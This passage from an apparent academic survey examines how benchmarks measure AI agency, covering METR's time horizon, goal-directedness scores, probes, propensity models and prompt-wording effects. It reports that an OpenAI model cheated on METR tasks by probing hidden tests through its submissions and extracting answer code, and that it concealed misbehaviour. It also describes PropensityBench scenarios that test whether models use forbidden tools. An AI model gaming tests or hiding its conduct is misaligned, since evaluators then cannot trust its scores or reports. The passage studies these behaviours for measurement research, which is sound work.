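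A score supports the claim that a system has some capacity only if a system with the capacity is more likely to get that score than one without it. In terms of odds,

odds after the test = odds before × *P*(score | capacity) / *P*(score | no capacity)

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a system can plan, and that it would pass a hard travel-booking test 60 per cent of the time if it can and 5 per cent of the time if it can't. A pass then raises the probability that the system can plan to 92 per cent. If the scaffold inserts a ready-made plan into the prompt, a system that can't plan might pass half the time, and a pass would raise the probability only to 55 per cent.

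A benchmark score can be good evidence of planning, tool use or recovery from errors, as long as the evaluator knows what the prompt and scaffold contributed. These enabling capacities help a system pursue its goals, if it has any. When a test states the goal and starts the system running, the system's chance of passing hardly depends on whether it has goals of its own or how far it acts on them unasked.

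### A worked case: METR's time horizon

The best-known attempt to express performance on long tasks as a single number is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains the calculation. The group works out how long a human expert needs for each task, runs the AI system on the tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent. A system with a five-hour horizon therefore completes about half of the tasks that take an expert five hours, however long the system itself runs.

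The tasks come from software engineering and research. The January 2026 version contains 228, including 31 that take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR moved to this version from an older set of 170 tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, though the models had not changed. These differences came mostly from the new tasks and random noise.

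Among Dung's dimensions, a time horizon is mainly relevant to planning, and human time is an imperfect proxy even for that. A task can take a person all day because each step depends on the one before, or because it involves a lot of reading and typing, which a language model does quickly. Presgraves observes that the measure captures directed autonomy, meaning how much a system can do once someone has told it to act.

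The result also depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports the model's time horizon at the two usual success rates, measured on the older set of tasks. At 50 per cent, the horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, the highest on record at the time. At 80 per cent, it was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Someone who judged agency by the 50 per cent figure would conclude that Opus 4.5 was well ahead of its predecessors, even though the 80 per cent figure shows hardly any change.

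A standard curve of this kind has the form

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply a *b* of about 0.58. With a *b* of 1, the 80 per cent horizon would have been 72 minutes instead of 27. On the flatter curve, the model fails about one in thirty of the tasks that take a person a minute, and still completes about a third of those that take sixteen hours. That doesn't look like a system that can follow a plan for about five hours and then loses the thread. More probably, particular tasks at every length call for some skill the model lacks, so that the horizon mixes gaps in skill with limits on planning. The data are also thin. The confidence interval for the 50 per cent figure runs from 110 minutes to more than 20 hours,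 and The Decoder reports that METR considers the upper end to be probably noise.

### Whether cheating counts for or against agency

METR (2026) met a harder problem in June, when it published its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The model cheated more often than any other public model that the group had tested with the same scaffold. By cheating, METR means raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The time horizon depends on what the evaluators do with such attempts:

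| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The second and third are far above 16 hours, and METR calls its measurements beyond that point unreliable with the current tasks. Leaving out the cheating attempts is consistent with Harding and Sharadin's reasoning, which discards outputs that were not attempts at the task. Here, it removed all the data for several of the informative long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

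METR concluded that the model's abilities were probably not far beyond those of the best existing systems. It relied partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.

All three treatments lose information that is useful for judging agency. If cheating counts as failure, a model that works out how to expose the hidden tests gets the same mark as one that gives up at the first error message, and if cheating counts as success, it gets the same mark as one that wrote working software.

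GPT-5.6 Sol's use of the intermediate submissions looks like planning on a small scale. Submitting code to learn about the tests is useful only because of what it makes possible later, and Dung requires sensitivity to that kind of value for planning. Nobody had told the model to do this. Breaking the rules doesn't show that a person lacks agency. An accountant who falsifies the books to meet a target is pursuing a goal, and others blame the accountant partly for that reason.

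The behaviour might also be a habit. If training had often rewarded a model for passing tests, the model could have learned to look for the tests wherever they might be, without representing what it gains by finding them. Dung would still count this as minimal goal-directedness, but not as the higher grade. An evaluator could adapt the animal experiments by telling the model that the hidden tests are out of date and that a person will grade the work by reading it. A model that went on extracting the tests would be acting more from habit than from the value of the result.

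Cheating is modest evidence that a system pursues a goal, though that goal may be a passing grade rather than what the user wanted. It is also a good reason to distrust the time horizon as evidence of long planning, because a system may need only a few steps to extract an answer even when the honest solution takes an expert two days. The standard method is therefore sensible for estimating capability, but someone assessing agency should record cheating separately and describe what the system did. The cheating rate alone would be hard to interpret, since METR believes it also depends on the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks.

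The model also concealed misbehaviour. Dung holds that one can normally see how autonomous a system is by watching it, but names deception as an exception. If a system hid what it was doing, its behaviour would be a less reliable guide to its agency, though the concealment itself would suggest a fairly capable agent.

### Objections in principle

Some philosophers think that no score, however carefully obtained, could show that present AI systems are agents. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny these systems even basic agency, which they define as goal-directed action that responds to the environment. A bacterium has basic agency because it continually adjusts itself and its movements to survive. They argue that an AI system optimises an outcome that its designers chose, within limits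 set by its training, so its goal-directedness is "more apparent than real".

Where a goal came from seems a weak reason to deny that a system has it. A bacterium did not choose survival as its aim, and natural selection fixed that aim at least as firmly as any programmer could. Formosa and colleagues also appeal to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose view of goals as aids to prediction underlies Dung's minimal standard. But Dung reaches the opposite verdict, with some justification, because that standard requires only that a system stably appear to pursue goals and that this appearance help predict its behavior. Formosa and colleagues' stronger argument is that language models don't learn from what happens to them while in use. This is an empirical claim, and a benchmark of learning during use would provide evidence about it. Formosa and colleagues don't rule out future artificial systems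 with basic agency.

Barandiaran and Almendros look further beneath performance, adopting three conditions for agency from earlier work on living systems. Individuality means that a system produces and maintains itself as something distinct from its surroundings. Normativity means that its need to keep itself going makes some things good for it and others bad. Interactional asymmetry means that it is the source of its exchanges with the environment and adjusts them by those norms. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane and chemistry, sugar is good for it because it would break down without food, and it does the swimming. A hospital patient for whom a nurse does everything has individuality and norms but lacks interactional asymmetry, because the nurse is the one acting.

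ChatGPT fails the individuality condition because people build and maintain it. It fails the normativity condition because nothing it does puts its existence at risk and its goals come from outside. The judgment on the third condition is less absolute. A bare language model only reacts to prompts, but Barandiaran and Almendros grant that a scaffold that feeds the model's output back to it makes the model more of a source of what happens.

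A benchmark has no bearing on whether a system maintains itself as a living thing does, but it can bear on some of the evidence about agency. Barandiaran and Almendros base their verdict on normativity partly on the claim that language models never realise a mistake unless prompted to look for it. The metrics Lassiter and Bent list include the share of multi-step tasks in which an agent recovers from its own early errors without help. A high figure would count against that claim, though the system would still have nothing at stake in succeeding.

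Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, raise a separate problem, that a score may not describe any stable agent. They argue that before anyone can say an agent has goals, it must be possible to distinguish it from its environment, recognise it as the same agent from moment to moment and across sessions, and describe it without contradiction. Language models make each of these hard. They keep no record of past exchanges unless the software puts it back into the prompt, they may answer the same question differently each time, and a small change of wording can change their apparent goals. Several agents can also run on one model at once.

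An average over many trials would hide such instability. A system that pursues a task one day and abandons it the next may score the same as one that behaves consistently on both days. Perrier and Bennett want developers to measure identity and consistency before, during and after deployment. Their objection is therefore the most testable of the three, and it concerns the area where the survey found no benchmark.

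Poor memory alone should not rule out agency. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to guide his actions. He is clearly an agent, and his notes serve him roughly as stored text serves a model. But he also has a body and lasting desires, which notes could not give him.

The functional reply to all three objections is that agency consists in how a system behaves and how its internal states work together, whatever the system is made of and wherever it came from. Dung argues that otherwise we would have to deny agency to an AI system identical to a human in behaviour and functional organisation, which seems implausible. In the version of the view that Barandiaran and Almendros set out before rejecting it, someone who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella has drawn an inference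 from a representation of the world, and a language model can draw the same inference from the same report. If thinking and acting consist of such inferences, it is hard to deny that language models think and act.

The disagreement is about whether an agent must have something at stake in what it does, and both sides could accept every published benchmark result without resolving it. A functionalist still needs more than a score, because a program that compares outcomes can earn the same score as one that acts from habit, even though the two are organised differently. To tell them apart, an evaluator would have to examine their algorithms or change the value of an outcome and see which program changes its behaviour.

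## Measuring goal-directedness separately from capability

Two students can get half marks in an exam for different reasons. One may have done her best, while the other could have solved every problem but stopped after an hour. A teacher could tell them apart if she had earlier watched each of them work on the same kinds of problem one at a time, because she would know what each could achieve with full effort.

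*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for language models. It defines goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Dung's definition is about whether a system has goals at all, whereas here the evaluator assigns the goal and measures how much of its capability the model uses to pursue it.

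### Comparing a result with full effort

The measure places a model's result on a scale between random behaviour and full use of its skills:

GD = (*R*actual − *R*random) / (*R*full − *R*random)

*R*actual is the model's average result on a task, *R*random is the average result of choosing actions at random, and *R*full is the average result the model would get if it fully used its relevant capabilities. A GD of 1 means the model fully used them, and a GD of 0 means it did no better than chance. A value above 1 would mean the evaluator had misjudged the model's capabilities.

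Nobody can observe *R*full directly. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by dividing a task into subtasks, testing the model on each separately, and simulating a model that performs each subtask just as well during the full task. They do this in Blocksworld, a text environment in which a model measures and stacks blocks by typing commands.

In the Information Gathering task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, but the model isn't given the heights. It can measure any block, with a typical error of 10 per cent of the height. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm for a single reading, 0.4 cm for the average of four readings and 0.2 cm for the average of sixteen. According to the prompt, several readings give a better idea of the true height, and the model can take any number of them.

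In the matching subtask, Height Estimation, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Flash took three readings and averaged them to get 9.26 cm, which was 0.2 cm below the true height. The experimenters collect these errors over many runs to assess how well the model measures.

The simulation then estimates each block's height by adding one of the model's recorded errors, drawn at random, to the true height. Suppose five blocks have true heights of 9.6, 9.1, 8.8, 7.0 and 5.9 cm, and the estimates are 9.4, 8.6, 9.1, 7.2 and 5.8 cm. The simulated model picks the first and third blocks and gets a tower of 18.4 cm, slightly below the best possible 18.7 cm. The program repeats this 10,000 times with block heights from the real runs, and *R*full is the average tower height. *R*random is the average height when the program picks two blocks at random in each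 round.

Here is an example with two invented models and five blocks:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair of blocks | 15.0 cm | 15.0 cm |
| Full use of measuring skill | 17.4 cm | 16.6 cm |
| Actual tower | 16.5 cm | 16.4 cm |
| GD | 1.5 / 2.4 ≈ 0.63 | 1.4 / 1.6 ≈ 0.88 |

Model A measures almost perfectly when measuring is its only task, and it would come first on an ordinary benchmark. But its towers are 0.9 cm lower than its skill allows, while Model B's fall short by only 0.2 cm. B is therefore the more goal-directed of the two, even though it builds the lower tower.

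The other three tasks add different kinds of work. In Cognitive Effort, the model knows the heights and must divide all the blocks between two towers so that the lower tower is as high as possible. The subtasks test how many arrangements the model can think of, how accurately it calculates their heights, and whether it picks the best one. Plan and Execute requires the model to build the towers as well. To make this harder, the software replaces a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and adds an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia to a fifth of its status reports. The Combined task is the same except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

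### What the models left unused

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each model on 30 random set-ups per task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks.

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they also seemed to fall somewhat short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, by an amount within the margin of error.

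The models had often taken too few measurements. Each took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one Combined run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got readings between 5.26 and 11.32 cm. Three of the readings were above 10 cm, although no block can exceed that. The model wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, but it did not, and it built suboptimal towers.

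A model can sensibly take fewer readings when building a tower than when stating a block's height, because it only needs to know which blocks are tallest. In a successful run with four blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro saved work by measuring the two most promising blocks four times each and the other two only once each. GD doesn't treat this as low effort because it compares the towers, not the number of readings. Most models that measured less, however, also built worse towers than their skill predicted.

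The goal-directedness (GD) scores were distinct from task performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a requested pair of towers when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the other models on Plan and Execute, so their GD there was lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes on Plan and Execute, but only about as many as expected from their skills, so their GD was very high.

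The models ranked in roughly the same order for goal-directedness on all four tasks. In a separate test, each model had to build a tower of 15 blocks that fell down at a certain height, and could then start again or give up. Willingness to rebuild matched the goal-directedness ranking except among the Gemini models. Everitt and colleagues conclude that goal-directedness may be a fairly stable property of a model. Eight models in one toy environment are a narrow basis for that conclusion, and the researchers want to see goal-directedness measured on hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

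They also tested whether prompting would change the result for Gemini 2.0 Flash on Information Gathering. They added a line to the general instructions telling the model either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement raised performance and discouragement lowered it, especially with five blocks. But even the encouraged model performed far below what it could have achieved with full use of its skills. This was one model on one task, so it is weak evidence about how much encouragement can help in general.

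### How far the assumptions hold

The estimate of *R*full depends on the model doing its best in the subtasks. A model C might take only one reading of each block in every task, even though it could take twenty. Its errors in Height Estimation would be large, so the simulation would predict a low tower. Its actual tower would be just as low, and its GD would be 1. GD doesn't reflect C's lack of effort because it only measures effort that a model makes in the subtasks and withholds in the larger task.

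Everitt and colleagues assume that small subtasks need less goal-directedness than long tasks. They argue that otherwise the models would have appeared fully goal-directed, or conversation length would have explained the drop in performance on long tasks. This is good evidence that models make less effort in larger tasks, but it doesn't show that they make a full effort in small ones. The researchers themselves use the number of readings in Height Estimation, one of the subtasks, as a second measure of goal-directedness, modelled on psychological tests in which volunteers decide when to stop. If models differ in effort on Height Estimation, their errors there don't measure what each could do at full effort. GD scores are therefore probably too high for models that make less than a full effort on every task.

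The scores could also be too low because language models often get worse as a conversation grows, so a poor tower might reflect a long context rather than a lack of effort. To check this, the researchers had the Gemini models do all the subtasks in a single conversation at least as long as the one in the full task. The models generally performed better than in the full task, so length was not the main cause of their poor performance there, though Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings.

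A model might also fail because it doesn't see how the subtasks fit together. Judging from the logs, this seems to have been rare. The models nearly always understood that they had to measure the blocks before choosing among them, but some needed prompting to realise that their first arrangement might not be the best one. The prompt for Cognitive Effort therefore tells the model that the problem effectively requires assessing every possible arrangement. This is reasonable if the aim is to rule out misunderstanding, but as with the longer prompt for Larch and Rowan, a high score is then little evidence of whether the model would have thought of the method itself.

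GD also measures only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. Everitt and colleagues compare this to animals, which always trade off a goal against saving energy. The reason for a low score hardly matters to a user who wants tall towers, but it matters a good deal for an assessment of agency, because a system that neglects its assigned goal may be pursuing another one.

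Two decisions about the data limit the results further. The researchers dropped runs that a model had not completed after about 100 steps. Most of these runs came from smaller models, and some may have failed for lack of the persistence the researchers wanted to measure. They also left out reasoning models, which generate a long train of thought before they answer, because in trials these models often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. The published scores are therefore weak evidence about the reasoning models that leading developers now release.

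### Scoring how well a goal explains behaviour

Earlier measures of goal-directedness don't require subtasks. They build on Dennett's view of goals as aids to prediction. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a comparison between two kinds of explanation. A "device" explanation gives a rule that links what the system perceives to what it does, such as "turn right at a wall". An "agent" explanation gives a goal and assumes that the system mostly takes the best available action towards it. If the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, then

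*P*(agent | path) = *P*(path | agent) / [*P*(path | agent) + *P*(path | device)]

where each probability on the right is an average over many possible goals or many possible rules.

Orseau and colleagues applied this to an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the object went in circles or followed the walls, the calculation classed it as a device with near certainty. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were nearly a thousand to one that it was an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, the odds were higher, at nearly 100,000 to one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule would seldom have led there. The calculation gave a random walk a 92 per cent probability of being a device.

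MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a degree. Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and can go either way. The evaluator makes a series of predictions for a mouse that wants the cheese, from one that hardly pursues it to one that always gets it, with each prediction otherwise as random as possible. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the amount by which the best of these predictions beats a random guess. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability *p*, this comes to

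MEG = ln 2 + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, one that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always goes towards it scores 0.69. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as easy to predict from the cheese's location.

The MEG score depends partly on skill. Suppose one mouse always goes where it smells cheese, but its nose is right only 80 per cent of the time. Another has a perfect nose but goes the wrong way on 20 per cent of trials. An evaluator who can see only the cheese and the mouse's movements would give both a MEG of 0.19. The GD formula gives them different scores if the evaluator tests their noses first. With a random success rate of 50 per cent, the first mouse has a GD of (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1, and the second has (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

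MacDermott and colleagues confirmed in a grid world that MEG falls towards zero as a policy takes more random actions. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even for a policy that pursued the target perfectly, because reaching an easy target is weak evidence of aiming at it. They therefore describe MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness, and warn that a low score doesn't show that a system isn't goal-directed.

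One advantage of MEG over GD is that the evaluator can search through many possible goals for the one that best explains the behaviour, which could in principle reveal a goal that nobody assigned. But the search needs limits, because any system that behaves in a fixed way is perfectly goal-directed towards behaving in exactly that way. Scoring a language model against the goal of producing the text it already produces would therefore tell us little. The calculation also requires the evaluator to run different policies in the same environment, and it may become impractical outside small examples.

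Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. In one of their cases, a stone takes the mouse's place. It can't move, so its behaviour is as good as its abilities allow and also no better than random. They accept that Everitt and colleagues' approach could in theory handle such cases, because it accounts for the stone's lack of ability. The formula is at least undefined for the stone, since the numerator and denominator are both zero.

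Rajcic and Søgaard's stronger objection is that goals can be described at any level of detail. A mouse that heads for the cheese may want this piece, any piece, or just something to eat, and its path in the maze is the same in each case. They conclude that a score only measures how well a formal model fits the system. This is a serious problem for discovering which goal a system has, but less so for GD, because the evaluator chooses the goal, and two evaluators who use the same tasks and subtasks should get about the same number. The number still depends on the chosen goal, however. If model A took "maximally high" to mean "reasonably high", its GD of 0.63 would understate how well it pursued the goal as it understood it.

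### Looking inside the model

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to recover a fact from these activations, such as the position of an object. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine probes with tests of behaviour in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model that reasons before it acts. The model received a complete text map of a grid and had to move to a goal square one step at a time.

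The researchers generated 300 grids, ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes, and gave the model ten attempts at each. The share of moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This counts against the idea that the model relied on a habit such as drifting to the right.

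Objects that looked like goals did affect the model. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games. If so, it was pursuing the goal in the prompt, with some interference from that association.

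A model that steps away from the goal may be pursuing it badly, or may be mistaken about where it is. To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a probe to classify each square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. The probe classified around 70 per cent of squares correctly. Its predicted positions for the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off, but it was less accurate for walls.

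Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's moves against these decoded maps. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, an average of 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded one, ranging from 37.4 per cent in mazes to 88.4 per cent in nearly open grids. If the decoded map shows the goal two columns too far to the left, for example, a wasted step to the left looks like a mistake about where the goal is rather than a failure to pursue it. Like the subtasks of Everitt and colleagues, the probe separates the information available to the model from how the model used it, but it does so by examining internal states rather than behaviour.

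The 57.9 per cent figure is probably too high, because any inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Across all moves, the decoded maps also fitted the model's behaviour slightly less well than the true grids did (82.5 per cent against about 87). The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

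Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once from its activations. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model had reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. It predicted all five of the first five moves correctly more often before the reasoning, at 7.3 per cent compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. This suggests that the model holds a rough plan early on and then concentrates on the next step. However, random guessing is an easy standard to beat, because a path across open floor often repeats the same move.

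Finding information in a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. The researchers tested whether it does by replacing some activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. They saw no effect when they changed a single layer at the points where the probes had worked.

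Even a perfect map of this kind would not show whether the model is trying to reach the goal square, because a model instructed to avoid the square would also have to represent its location. The probes are useful for explaining failures once there is other evidence that the model is pursuing the goal, and here that evidence comes from its behaviour.

### When too much of a tendency causes failure

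In Blocksworld, extra readings carry no penalty, so a model can't lose points for being too persistent. In other settings persistence can do harm, as when a system retries a failed payment forty times and may charge the customer each time. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure tendencies that can be too strong as well as too weak.

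They start from a standard model of capability in educational testing, in which the probability of success is

*P*(success) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the capability of the person or system, *b* is the difficulty of the task, and *a* sets how steeply the curve rises. The probability of success is one half when capability equals difficulty, and it always rises with capability. METR's time horizon is based on a curve of this type, with the logarithm of the time a human takes as the difficulty.

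For a propensity, each task has a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, and the model multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

*P*(success) = *A* σ(*a*′(θ − *l*)) σ(*a*′(*u* − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and the product peaks halfway between the limits. The factor *A* raises the peak to 1, and the adjusted steepness *a*′ keeps the probability near one half at each limit, even when the limits are close together. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the falling curve disappears, leaving the ordinary capability curve.

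Persistence can illustrate the formula, though Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did not test it. Suppose that a scale of persistence runs from −3, for a system that gives up at the first error, to +3, for one that never stops. A payment task might have limits of −1 and +1, because the system should retry once or twice and then ask the customer. With *a* = 1, the formula gives a system at 0 a success probability of 100 per cent, one at +1 about 57 per cent, and one at +2 about 7 per cent. A system at −2 also succeeds about 7 per cent of the time, so a benchmark score would not distinguish a system that gives up too easily from one that retries too often.

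The propensities they did test were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and the habit of answering questions beyond one's knowledge, which they call ultracrepidarianism. For each, they wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions, so that lack of skill would seldom cause a wrong answer. One question might offer a red pot with $100 and a blue pot with $101, where even a slight preference for red would lead to the wrong choice. If the blue pot held $200, only a strong preference would lead to that choice. GPT-4.1 set the limits for each question from written guidelines, and the researchers found the θ that best fitted each model's answers.

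The researchers shifted the twelve models' tendencies with system prompts, the general instructions that come before a user's request, at seven levels from −3 to +3. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the measured value had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the instructed level. Most of the exceptions concerned extraversion. The method can therefore detect a change in behaviour, but here an instruction caused the change. The values measured without a system prompt are more informative for judging agency, and they varied a good deal. Llama 3.2, for example, was strongly risk-seeking by default, at −2.79.

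To see whether propensities help predict behaviour on other tasks, the researchers trained a program to forecast which questions a model would get right. One version used ratings of the capabilities each question requires, and another also used ratings of the propensities it calls for. They measured accuracy as the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable, adding the rating for ultracrepidarianism (the tendency to give answers beyond one's knowledge) raised the average from 0.67–0.69 to 0.69–0.70.

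They repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks that were not designed with propensities in mind. When the program predicted results on a benchmark it had not seen in training, adding the propensity ratings improved the forecast by 0.019 on average, a small but statistically significant gain. When it had seen other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015 and not significant. Because the added ratings described the questions rather than the models, the test supports the claim that propensities matter for success but doesn't directly show that a θ measured on one set of questions holds for another.

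A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026), extends the method to many more traits, with guidelines and 8,376 questions for 28 propensities. Persistence is not among them, but similar traits such as conscientiousness and the need for achievement are. GPT-4o wrote the questions to fit given limits, and GPT-5.1 rated them without seeing those limits. Its ratings matched the limits exactly on 30.5 per cent of the questions and were within one level at both ends on 83.2 per cent.

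An error of one level is large on a seven-level scale. In the payment example, one level separates a system that always succeeds from one that fails almost half the time. Each question in the battery is meant to detect either too much of a trait or too little, but not both, so an evaluator needs both kinds of question to place a system on the scale. Romero and colleagues call their check a test of internal consistency because there is no independent record of the right limits. They have not yet used the battery to estimate the propensities of any AI system.

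## How prompt wording changes agency indicators

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues made models more or less risk-averse by telling them how risk-averse to be. Evaluators rarely want their wording to have that effect, but phrases that nobody meant as instructions can also change the result. Wording can affect the result through the surface format of a question, how strongly the prompt states a goal, the names of the tools, the priority of one instruction over another, and signs that the situation is a test. These effects call for different conclusions. The test probably has a fault if a model behaves differently because the answer options carry numbers instead of letters, but a change in behavior caused by changing which of two instructions takes priority may be the most informative result of the experiment.

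### Surface format

A reader takes "A:" and "(1)" for two ways of labelling the same answer, but a language model receives different tokens and computes different numbers from them. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use some calculus to explain how such differences can carry through to the output. Let *f*(*x*) be the log probability of a particular next token, where *x* stands for the prompt in numerical form. If rewording changes *x* to *x*′, then approximately

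*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*) ≈ ∇*f*(*x*) · (*x*′ − *x*)

where the gradient ∇*f*(*x*) describes how quickly the log probability changes as the prompt changes. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of the right-hand side:

|∇*f*(*x*) · (*x*′ − *x*)| ≤ ‖∇*f*(*x*)‖ × ‖*x*′ − *x*‖

Liu and Chu found that large language models spread apart prompts that have the same meaning, whereas smaller neural networks cluster similar inputs. This spread makes the last factor large, so the limit on how much the output can change is high. A high limit does not guarantee a large change, but Liu and Chu report that the limit correlates strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

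Researchers had observed for some years that prompt wording affects benchmark results. Sclar and colleagues (2023) and Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) are among the standard references, and Mizrahi and colleagues' large study found significant differences in accuracy between variants of the same prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, switching the option labels from letters to numbers also reversed the ranking of four open models.

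That last example comes from *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025). Hua and colleagues think the usual scoring methods cause much of the sensitivity to prompt wording. Some graders search the output for a fixed pattern, and others compare only the probabilities the model gives to the listed options. Either method can mark a model wrong when it would give the correct answer in different words. Hua and colleagues therefore ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and scored the answers both in the usual way and with a second language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

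Hua and colleagues found that the judge removed most of the variation between templates. With the usual scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 per cent depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, and it fell to half a point with the judge. Model rankings also became more consistent. The average Spearman's rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. The judge made almost no difference on a mathematics benchmark whose ordinary grader already recognises equivalent expressions.

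This is a strong objection to older figures on prompt sensitivity, but some of the effect remains. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. On 27 per cent of the questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the figure was 48 per cent. Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, as long as about as many become right as become wrong. Someone comparing accuracy can ignore these changes, but they matter to someone who wants to know whether a system will act in a certain way in a particular situation.

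*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) measures how much a small change of template alters the most important interactions between parts of the input in 50 open models. The results agree well with how consistent the models' answers are, but they distinguish finer degrees of sensitivity than answer consistency does.

The objection about scoring is weaker for many agency indicators because they record actions. A log of tool calls shows whether a system deleted a file, however the system describes what it did. But the evaluator still has to decide which actions count, and a narrow rule can cause the same kind of error as a narrow answer key.

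### How strongly the prompt states a goal

A goal in a prompt competes with the model's other learned tendencies, such as keeping answers short or avoiding harm, and stronger wording can give the goal more weight. Everitt and colleagues found a modest effect of this kind when they added a line of encouragement in Blocksworld. In a much larger experiment, the goal conflicted with an explicit prohibition.

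*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) puts models into 979 simulated workplace scenarios. In each, the model has a task and two tools that could complete it, one permitted and one harmful. The general instructions name the harmful tool, describe the consequences of using it and forbid its use. The permitted tool always returns an error attributed to a fault elsewhere in the system, so the model must keep trying, give up or break the rule. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model uses the harmful tool at least once.

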